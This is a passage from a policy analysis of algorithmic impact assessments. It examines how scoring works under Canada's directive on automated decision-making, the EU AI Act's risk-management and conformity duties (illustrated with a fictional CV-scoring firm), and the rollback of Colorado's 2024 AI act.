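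The score reflects little of what could happen to a person whose pay is wrong. The department's answers on rights, equality, health and economic interests earned five points in total, while some answers about data and connections earned four points each. The department rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact", although the tool helps to settle what people are owed. Its justification was about the prototype, which ran on synthetic data. The highest of the four ratings was "moderate", for health and well-being, but the department explained it by citing a benefit, that staff would have less tedious work, which the questionnaire then counted as a risk.

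### Crossing a cut-off

Because the deduction is all or nothing, a single point can change a system's level. Suppose a system's raw score is 95, which is 56% of the maximum in the current edition. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level 3 and a human has to make the final decision. With 62, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system may make that decision without a human. The extra point could come from a measure unrelated to the system's main danger.

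Real assessments have come close to the threshold for a deduction. In a Government of Canada (2023) assessment, an immigration tool had a raw score of 52 and received 35 mitigation points, two fewer than the pay assistant, with no deduction. It was also at Level 2.

One employment insurance analyst submitted two assessments for nearly the same job. The first, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-off project, covered a model that sorted old claims by whether recalculating them would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers could then close the "no change" cases. The raw score was 27, which meant Level 2. The department later assessed a similar model with a newer edition of the questionnaire. The raw score rose to 30, but the level fell to 1, which removed the requirements for expert review and public notice.

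The explanation is probably that the level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. If the cut-offs were the same, the older edition's maximum must have been below about 108 for 27 points to exceed a quarter of it, and the newer edition's must have been about 120 or more for 30 points to stay within a quarter. The secretariat had added questions, so a system that scored few points on them looked safer.

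Some answers also changed. In the first assessment, the analyst answered yes when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the second, the answer was no. Neither document gives a reason for the change, and it is hard to see why employment insurance would have become less contentious.

### What stops a department from choosing kind answers

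Even without profits to protect, backlogs and budgets can give departments a reason to seek a low score, and the instructions make that easier. If a team does not know the answer to a question, the secretariat tells it to "select the lowest score option". This is strict for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit. For risk questions it rewards ignorance, because a team that never found out whether its system creates barriers for disabled people can record the answer that adds the fewest points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online form, also displays the score, and teams may use it as often as they need. This helps them compare designs, but it equally helps them find which answer to change to lower the score.

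A senior official is responsible for the assessment, the public can read it, and the department should be ready to produce evidence for its answers on request. Privacy officials review the assessment before publication, and the secretariat oversees compliance. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to violations with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review from Level 2 upwards and lets the department choose the reviewers. Expert review is probably the best safeguard, but a department that understates its system's risk enough to reach Level 1 avoids the expert who might have questioned its answers.

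The secretariat seems to have noticed some of this. In November 2024 it circulated a draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), that would have reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. Before launch, departments would also send the secretariat a summary showing that the system was fair and met the directive's requirements. The June 2025 amendments made senior officials more accountable and strengthened the rules on testing and monitoring.

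### How many systems have an assessment

At least 16 assessments are public. They cover facial recognition for passports, the check of vaccination records in the ArriveCAN travel app, and tools for veterans' benefits, visa applications and air cargo. The passport and ArriveCAN assessments are on the Open Government Portal.

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with over 400 entries from 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Comparing 16 with 400 supports few conclusions, because 16 is a minimum and the register and the directive cover different systems. Many entries in the register are early research or proofs of concept, and others have no part in decisions about individuals, so the directive does not cover them. The register also omits some systems that the directive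 covers, such as rule-based software not usually called AI.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. That figure doesn't show how many are exempt, because internal systems can also need an assessment, as the pay assistant did. The fields that Das and colleagues list for each entry, such as purpose, vendor and data sources, do not include an impact level. Canada thus has a milder form of New York's problem, because outsiders can find the assessments that exist but cannot tell which ones are missing. The register is also a poor way to find departments that never wrote an assessment, because the government compiled it partly from published ones.

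In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promises a second edition of its AI register by the end of 2026. It plans to include how departments trained each model and how they look for bias. These additions may help, but Das and colleagues would want more than extra technical fields. They argue that the register describes AI as a reliable tool and leaves out the discretion and training of the people who operate it, which gives the public "visibility without contestability".

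### Whether the assessments are any good

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The paper criticised the subjective yes-or-no questions, which left no room to elaborate, and found little discussion of why the system might cause harm. The secretariat has since added more detailed questions and more space for explanations.

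Judging by the second employment insurance assessment, space for explanations won't fix the problem on its own. The analyst pasted the same two sentences about reducing the backlog into six answers, including those on why the effects on people's rights and on their equality would be small. The explanation for the environmental effect was about officers' workload.

The first assessment was more informative. It put the model's accuracy in identifying "no change" claims at 90% and the probability of a change at around 10%. If the second figure refers to all the claims, a program that labelled every one of them "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. The form had no question about how the model compared with such a simple rule. The analyst also estimated that a wrongly closed claim would cost the claimant a median of $300 and an average of $900. The second assessment mentions the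 same kind of error but omits the amounts.

Official reviews have openly acknowledged problems in general terms. When it announced one review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that "critical gaps" limited the directive's effectiveness. The officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

Some readers do use the assessments. For the same research, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised, the World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how algorithms affect his clients' cases. A lawyer can use what an assessment discloses to bring a challenge on a client's behalf. But the disclosures are limited. According to the 2023 immigration assessment, the tool's rules may stay secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

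There is less evidence that assessments changed any system. Benoit Deshaies, then the acting director responsible for the scheme at the secretariat, credited it with greater awareness of risks, more accurate decisions and better services when he spoke to a British parliamentary group in 2022. In the transcript, the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*, he gives no figures and names no project that a department altered or dropped because of its assessment.

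Such projects may exist, but there would be little public record of them. Departments have to publish only the final assessment, and they do not have to publish one for a project they abandon before launch.

### Harms that nobody foresees

Christian Sandvig's worry about unforeseeable harms, in the testimony on openparliament.ca, applies especially to a fixed list of questions. He said that many scandals involving algorithms seem to have produced results no one would have wanted. An assessment might make developers think harder and build something different, he said, but it might also have missed those results because nobody could have imagined them.

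The secretariat accepts in its guidance that risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development. It therefore calls for repeating the assessment throughout the system's life, more often for systems that affect many people or reach Level 3 or 4. Deshaies adds that teams should start early, while the design can still change, and should include lawyers, privacy specialists, the people who will operate the system and those it will affect. A wider team should foresee more risks, though it will still miss some.

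Repeating the questionnaire only helps if somebody has noticed the harm in the meantime. The 2024 draft addressed this more directly than the questionnaire does, by making departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every human override of the system, and then act on what they found. But complaints can miss some harms. In the employment insurance project, officers recalculate a closed claim if the claimant asks about it, but a Level 1 system requires no notice, so a claimant who is owed $300 may never know to ask. The department's random manual checks of "no change" claims are more likely to find that person.

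## The EU AI Act's risk file and conformity assessment

Unlike Canada's directive, the European Union's AI Act applies to private companies, and it imposes much heavier duties. Before a company sells a high-risk system in the EU, it must assemble a file of evidence that the system meets the law's requirements and declare in writing that it does. It must then keep the file available to inspectors for ten years.

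No company has yet had to produce such a file. The duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Researchers have studied some documentation that companies drew up early, but there is no record of compliance with the high-risk duties, so for now researchers can judge only how the duties are designed.

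Tamis, a fictional small company in Lyon, sells a program that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. Tamis is the provider and each employer is a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out their duties.

### Whether the tool is high-risk

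An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes education, credit, policing and employment. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. Advertising counts as well as the manual, so Tamis cannot avoid the high-risk classification by marketing its tool to recruiters and then writing in the instructions that it is not for hiring. If another firm sells a general program for ranking documents and never mentions hiring, an employer that uses it to rank applicants legally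 becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. If the original firm clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it does not have to hand over its documentation, and the employer would have to write a technical file about software whose workings it cannot inspect.

A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk although its use is on the list. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

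- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing human assessments unless a person properly reviews them.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Tamis can't avoid the high-risk classification by calling its scores preparatory, even though a recruiter makes the final choice. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring someone's suitability for a job from their CV is profiling. A program that only converted CVs into a common layout would have a much better case for exemption.

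A provider that uses this exemption must write down its reasoning before the sale, give it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states kept it with a simpler form. Keeping it was a good decision because the database will at least name the companies that claimed the exemption, which partly avoids New York's problem of null compliance. The database will still omit companies that decided their product was never on the list.

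The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, open for comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, points out that the guidelines will not be binding and do not explain how to meet the duties that apply once a system is high-risk.

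### The risk cycle

Article 9 requires Tamis to run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. Tamis must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. These might include a tendency to mark down career gaps, which would hurt mothers and carers, and a tendency to undervalue foreign degrees. Tamis can leave out risks that it could not reasonably reduce through design or better information, such as an employer ignoring the scores to hire a relative of the boss.

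Tamis then estimates each risk, which the Act defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The estimate has to cover intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Suppose Tamis instructs recruiters to read every CV. A recruiter with 900 applications and one afternoon to review them will probably reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs. Tamis can foresee this misuse, so its estimate has to include it.

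Tamis must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks that remain, such as hiding the score until the recruiter has opened the CV. It must also give employers information and, where appropriate, training. So if Tamis can remove the model's penalty for career gaps, it can't leave the penalty in and warn employers about it in the manual instead.

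Tamis must test the tool before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it fixed beforehand. The Act does not prescribe either. Suppose Tamis chooses the women's impact ratio. It knows that chance affects any sample, so it decides that the bottom of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.8. With *n* women and *n* men in the test, and selection rates *w* and *m*, the usual approximate interval is:

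(*w* / *m*) × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − *w*) / (*n* × *w*) + (1 − *m*) / (*n* × *m*)])

Tamis tests two versions on the CVs of 2,000 women and 2,000 men.

| Version | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty for career gaps | 360 | 440 | 0.82 | 0.72–0.93 |
| Without the penalty | 392 | 408 | 0.96 | 0.85–1.09 |

The first version fails and the second passes. If Tamis had been able to choose its test after seeing the results, it could have picked the plain four-fifths rule, and the first version would have passed with 0.82. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, but Tamis could still have chosen a lenient threshold, such as 0.7, from the start. So the EU's law, unlike New York's, requires a pass mark but lets the provider set it.

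To run such a test for ethnic origin, Tamis needs data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally bars it from using. The Act makes an exception where the data is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. Tamis must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The Omnibus extended the exception to deployers, so an employer may check its own results too. Even with the exception, Tamis has to find applicants willing to state their ethnic origin.

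The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk. The Act requires that it "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Suppose Tamis's clients screen 100,000 people a year, including 2,000 who are well qualified but trained abroad. The tool wrongly gives 10% of those 2,000 a low score, against 5% of equally qualified people who trained locally. So 200 of them lose a fair chance each year, 100 more than would at the local error rate. Tamis tried better training data but could not close the gap. It now has to decide whether 100 extra wrongly low scores a year are acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit.

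### The technical file

Tamis records this work in its technical documentation, which must exist before the first sale. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the version before the Omnibus, they include:

- the tool's intended purpose, version and instructions for use
- the main design choices, what the model optimises for, and where its training data came from
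- the test methods and metrics, any potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the tool's limits, its accuracy for particular groups, and the unintended results Tamis can foresee
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale
- the changes Tamis has made to the tool over its lifetime
- the technical standards it applied, or what it did instead

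The signed test reports and the list of changes would be the best evidence on whether assessment alters products. If Tamis included a failed test in its file, an inspector could find the failure in March, a deleted input in April and a pass in May. That would be third-level evidence, but researchers will not normally be able to use it, because authorities must keep what they obtain confidential.

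Small companies may fill in a simplified form. The Omnibus also opened that form to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Besides the technical file, which describes one product, Tamis needs a quality management system, which describes how the company works. The Act lists 13 elements for this system, including written procedures for design, testing, data handling, product changes and incident reports. Another element sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. A five-person firm's system can be less extensive than a multinational's, but its product has to meet the same requirements.

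### Who checks the file before sale

Tamis checks its own file. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the conformity assessment follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside party. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical file, and verifies that it designed the product and planned the monitoring as the file describes.

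The alternative is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A provider of facial recognition software can choose between a notified body and internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications, where those exist. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the assessment procedure in their sector's law, which may involve an outside assessor.

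If Tamis's own assessment finds that the tool complies, Tamis signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and attaches the CE mark. It also registers itself and the tool in the EU database. Importers and distributors must check that the mark and the declaration are present before they pass a system on, but this check does not cover whether the documents are accurate.

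A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that Tamis planned and described in its original file do not count as substantial. This exception suits a model that keeps learning after sale, but it also gives providers a reason to describe future updates as broadly as they can.

### After the sale

Tamis must collect information on how the tool performs in use and feed it back into the risk cycle. This is difficult for hiring software because employers can tell Tamis how high scorers do at work, but not how low scorers would have done, since nobody hired them. If the tool wrongly marks down foreign degrees, the routine data from clients will include very few of the people whose work would show the mistake. Tamis could ask some employers to interview a random sample of low scorers, which would probably teach it more than any amount of routine data.

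The Act originally required the Commission to write a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template so that each provider can fit its plan to its own organisation. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of providers like Tamis begin.

Employers must also monitor the tool. If an employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform Tamis and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The employer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

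Providers must report serious incidents to the authority. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by Tamis's tool should count. Under the 2024 text from the Council of the EU, the deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

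Incident reporting suits a surgical robot better than a hiring tool. When a robot injures a patient, there is a specific event to report. Bias in hiring can be spread across thousands of rejections that each look ordinary, and it becomes visible only when someone compares outcomes between groups. A provider that looks less carefully will therefore become aware of fewer incidents. The monitoring duty is supposed to prevent this, so an inspector who sees no incident reports from a company should ask what it has been measuring.

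When one company builds both a general-purpose model and the system on top of it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system and receives the reports, as Orrick explains. The model is subject to separate duties.

### When the employer must assess the tool too

Tamis's file covers the tool in general, while the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 covers one organisation's use of it. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out this assessment before they first use most systems on the Annex III list. Any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. A city council that buys Tamis's tool needs an assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys it does not, even if it screens more people.

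The council describes where the tool fits into its hiring, how long and how often it will use the tool, and which groups the tool may affect. It sets out the specific risks to those groups, using information from Tamis. It explains who will oversee the tool, what the council will do if something goes wrong, and how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office. Since the Omnibus, the council may refer to its data protection impact assessment or include parts of it to avoid duplication.

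The council does not have to wait for approval. Unlike Canada's assessment, the council's does not produce a score that triggers safeguards, and Article 27 does not require it to consult the people affected. The council may rely on the provider's existing assessment or on its own from a similar case. Reuse is sensible when many councils buy the same tool, but copied text was already a weakness in Canada.

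### What the public can see

Most of the evidence stays between companies and authorities. The table combines the Act as amended with the database contents in the 2024 text.

| Document | The public | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for declaring a listed system not high-risk | A short database entry | The full reasons, on request |
| Technical file, including risk records and test reports | Nothing | On request, for ten years |
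| Quality management system | Nothing | On request, for ten years |
| Declaration of conformity | A copy in the database | On request, for ten years |
| Instructions for use | In the database, except for policing and migration | On request |
| Serious incident reports | No duty to publish | The provider must send them |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A summary, if the deployer is a public body | The deployer must send the results |

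The instructions for use are the most informative public document. They must state the tool's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it risky and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. A rejected applicant could look up Tamis's tool and perhaps learn that it does worse with foreign degrees. Entries for policing, migration and border control systems go into a closed part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. People who face those systems therefore have less chance of finding out about them than job applicants do, even though they usually have more at stake.

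### Why the EU postponed the duties

According to the Omnibus's recitals, the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities and assessment bodies were too. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn general duties into instructions engineers can follow. If a company follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

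One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act, and it has applied since 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The rest were still in development that month. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports how far several drafts had progressed by July.

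| Subject | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation expected in September |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Consultation expected in September |

So Tamis has an official standard for organising its company, but none for the questions that matter most to applicants.

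The case for the delay is reasonable. A provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the law required, perhaps with the help of paid consultants, and then redo the work once the standards arrived. In countries without a working authority, no regulator would have reviewed that work.

But the lack of standards was a weaker excuse for Tamis than for a maker of facial recognition software. Even without standards, Tamis could use internal control and do what the Act already required, which was to look for risks, test against fixed thresholds and document everything. The delay leaves applicants without the protection for another 16 months and has shown the standards bodies that the deadline can move.

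The delay also exempts more products. A system already on the market when the duties start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers the whole type and model, so if Tamis sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without a risk file. A competitor that launches in January 2028 needs the full file from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last long, but it gives providers a reason to put off a major redesign, including one that would make the tool fairer.

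In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost deployers €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These forecasts predate the law's final form. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain systems. That figure comes from a trade news site, not the Commission itself, so it warrants some caution.

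### Should providers grade themselves?

Tamis identifies its own risks, chooses the metric, sets the passing threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration of conformity. Selbst worried about this kind of discretion. A company whose revenue depends on a launch date is poorly placed to judge whether its system should launch.

An outside assessor might do no better than the provider, as some of New York's audits showed, and in the EU, too, the provider usually chooses its notified body. But EU assessors have to meet more conditions than New York's. A national authority must approve and monitor each notified body. A body that refuses to approve a provider's quality management system must tell all the others, which makes it harder for the provider to shop around for a lenient one.

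Capacity is also a problem, because thousands of hiring, credit and education tools may need an assessment and only approved organizations, called notified bodies, can do the work. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission will struggle to judge how well internal control has worked until companies have used it for a few years.

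The better reply is that other checks are supposed to back up self-assessment. Under the 2024 text, authorities can obtain the technical file and the training and test data. They can demand the source code if testing and the other evidence are not enough. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. So an EU authority could rerun Tamis's test and punish a false declaration.

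The regulator also has to use its inspection powers. New York's agency missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors later found at the same companies, and EU countries were late even in setting up their authorities. Self-assessment seems defensible for a hiring tool if inspectors open one file in ten, because Tamis then has good reason to write an honest one. If they open one in ten thousand, the CE mark on Tamis's tool reflects only the company's own judgment that it complies.

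### How much risk is acceptable?

The Act requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it or by what measure. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. Two companies with identical tools and test results could reach opposite conclusions about the 100 foreign-trained applicants, and each could defend its conclusion from the text.

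Lawmakers had reason to leave "acceptable" undefined, since no single number could cover a hiring tool, an exam marker and a system that controls a water supply. The Act also limits the provider's judgement, because a provider may not accept a risk that it could feasibly design out. Tamis therefore has to remove the career-gap penalty even if it considers the risk acceptable. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers, whatever Tamis has decided about its residual risk.

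The order of safeguards does not help with risks that a provider cannot reduce any further. Sometimes the provider should not sell the product, but a company will rarely decide that on its own.

The risk management standard may help when it arrives, for example by requiring providers to set their criteria for acceptable risk before testing and to explain them. It is very unlikely to set a maximum number of qualified people whom a hiring tool may wrongly reject. That would be a political decision made by a technical committee, and there are already doubts about how open those committees are. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in AI standards. The inquiry's papers include calls to publish the committees' minutes and better balance the interests represented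 on them. If the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own specifications, and elected politicians could at least question it about them.

Publishing the judgement would be an easier improvement. The public instructions for use may show that Tamis's tool makes twice as many mistakes with foreign-trained applicants, but Tamis's reasons for finding that acceptable will be in the technical file, which applicants cannot read.

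## Colorado and South Korea

Colorado, like the EU, postponed its law on high-risk AI. Its legislature then replaced it with one that requires no impact assessment. South Korea's law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government put off investigations and fines for at least a year.

### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A factor was substantial if it helped with the decision and could change the outcome. This test was broader than New York's because a score could meet it even if it counted no more than a writing sample.

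Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people in Colorado from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. It makes a company responsible for failing to do what a careful company would have done about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen, but not for every discriminatory result.

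Suppose Tamis, the fictional CV-scoring company, had sold its tool to a Denver retailer with 400 employees. Tamis would have owed the retailer documents on:

- the tool's foreseeable uses and its known harmful uses
- the type of training data, and how Tamis had checked it for bias
- how Tamis had tested the tool for discrimination before the sale, and what it had done about the risks
- the tool's limitations, and how staff should use and monitor it

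Tamis also had to supply, as far as feasible, whatever the retailer needed for its own assessment, though it could withhold trade secrets.

The retailer needed a risk management programme and had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the tool's purpose, its foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them, its input data and outputs, and how the retailer monitored it. The retailer had to include only information it reasonably knew or could obtain. It also had to list "any metrics" it used to evaluate the tool, but the act did not require it to use any, so an assessment could comply without including an impact ratio. The attorney general could demand a copy of the assessment, but the public could not get one through the state's open-records law.

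The act's best provision was probably its disclosure rule. If Tamis discovered that its tool had probably discriminated against applicants, or a customer credibly reported that it had, Tamis had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. Other employers using the tool would therefore have learned of a problem that one retailer found.

### Protection for companies that follow a framework

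A company that met the act's requirements gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general could rebut with evidence. This made the paperwork useful in court, but it also rewarded symbolic compliance, since a retailer with a complete but shallow assessment would have started any case with an advantage.

A separate defence applied to companies that had broken the law and fixed the problem themselves. The company had to have found the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent recognised framework.

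The retailer could not use this defence if a newspaper exposed the bias before the retailer found it, however closely it had followed the NIST framework. That gave companies a reason to look for problems, whereas a New York employer that publishes a bad audit mainly creates evidence for a lawsuit against itself. But the defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still sue under older discrimination law.

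### What became of the act

Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" in May 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He warned that its compliance regime was complex and needed refinement before the start date of 1 February 2026.

Legislators could not agree on the refinements. The law firm Moore & Van Allen writes in *Colorado's AI Act* that they considered limiting the act to employment and public safety in a special session in August 2025, but only delayed it. The official summary in Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025) gives the new date as 30 June 2026.

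Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. xAI argued, among other things, that the act unconstitutionally regulated commerce outside Colorado, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, suspended enforcement with the agreement of both sides. The attorney general may not investigate or act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement for the act passed in the same legislative session.

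Legislators introduced that replacement four days later. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its text, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), imposes no duty of care and does not require impact assessments.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
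| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, tests for discrimination and safeguards | Uses, data categories, known limitations and instructions |
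| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| After a decision against someone | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation within 30 days, then correction of data and human review on request, the review only if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, such as version numbers and change logs, for three years |

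The reduction in what the developer must document matters almost as much as the loss of the assessment. Tamis must still disclose the limitations it knows about, but it no longer has to describe how it tested for discrimination. A developer that never tests will know of fewer limitations to disclose.

A separate Colorado law, the state's privacy act, still requires a data protection assessment when a company processes personal data in a way that creates a heightened risk of harm. In EPIC's 2023 comparison, it was the only enacted state privacy law that called for bias testing. But it generally does not protect job applicants, so it would not replace the retailer's assessment of a hiring tool.

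Lawyers usually say the 2024 act never took effect. The 2026 text is less clear, because its repeal of the act starts only on 1 January 2027, which appears to leave the old duties in force for the second half of 2026. This makes little practical difference while the court order bars the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the act, from doing so.

The order could also delay enforcement of the new law. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and xAI then has 28 days to request its injunction. If the rules came out in mid-December, xAI could file in mid-January, and companies would be safe from enforcement until two weeks after the ruling. Enforcement may be light even then, because the legislature assumed in its budget for the new act that the attorney general's department needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

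### The argument over cost and small firms

Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell said the 2024 act would have a "chilling effect" on technology businesses and "actually ran some off", according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026). The law firm Taft reports in *Colorado Act Legislation* that many in the industry had predicted firms would avoid the state. A count of firms that left would be much better evidence than either statement.

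The complaint about vagueness was stronger. Companies had to take "reasonable" care against "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and two months before the start date they still had no rules explaining what those terms meant. In a court filing quoted by StateScoop, the attorney general said he did not intend to write any until the legislative session ended.

Assessment duties are harder on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. Assessing a CV tool takes about the same work whether the company has ten customers or ten thousand. By the European Commission's 2021 estimates, compliance and verification for one system would cost about 1% of annual sales for a start-up with sales of €1 million, and about 0.001% for a company with €1 billion.

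Colorado's 2024 act eased the compliance burden on deployers but not on developers. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk management programme and impact assessment if it used the tool as intended and did not train it on its own data. Larger employers could cover several comparable tools in one assessment, or reuse one written for another law. But a five-person company that built a CV tool owed its customers the same documents as a multinational. The small technology firms that called the act too burdensome therefore had a better case than small employers.

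The 2026 act has no exemption for small deployers, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, but they have less need of one. The old act exempted small employers from the programme, the assessment and a public statement on their website, and the new act drops all three for everyone. Small employers already had to give applicants notices under the old act.

Businesses still want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. Crenshaw also criticises the state for not publishing a cost estimate for the rules. That criticism is fair, and an estimate in 2024 would have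 helped to test the industry's own claims.

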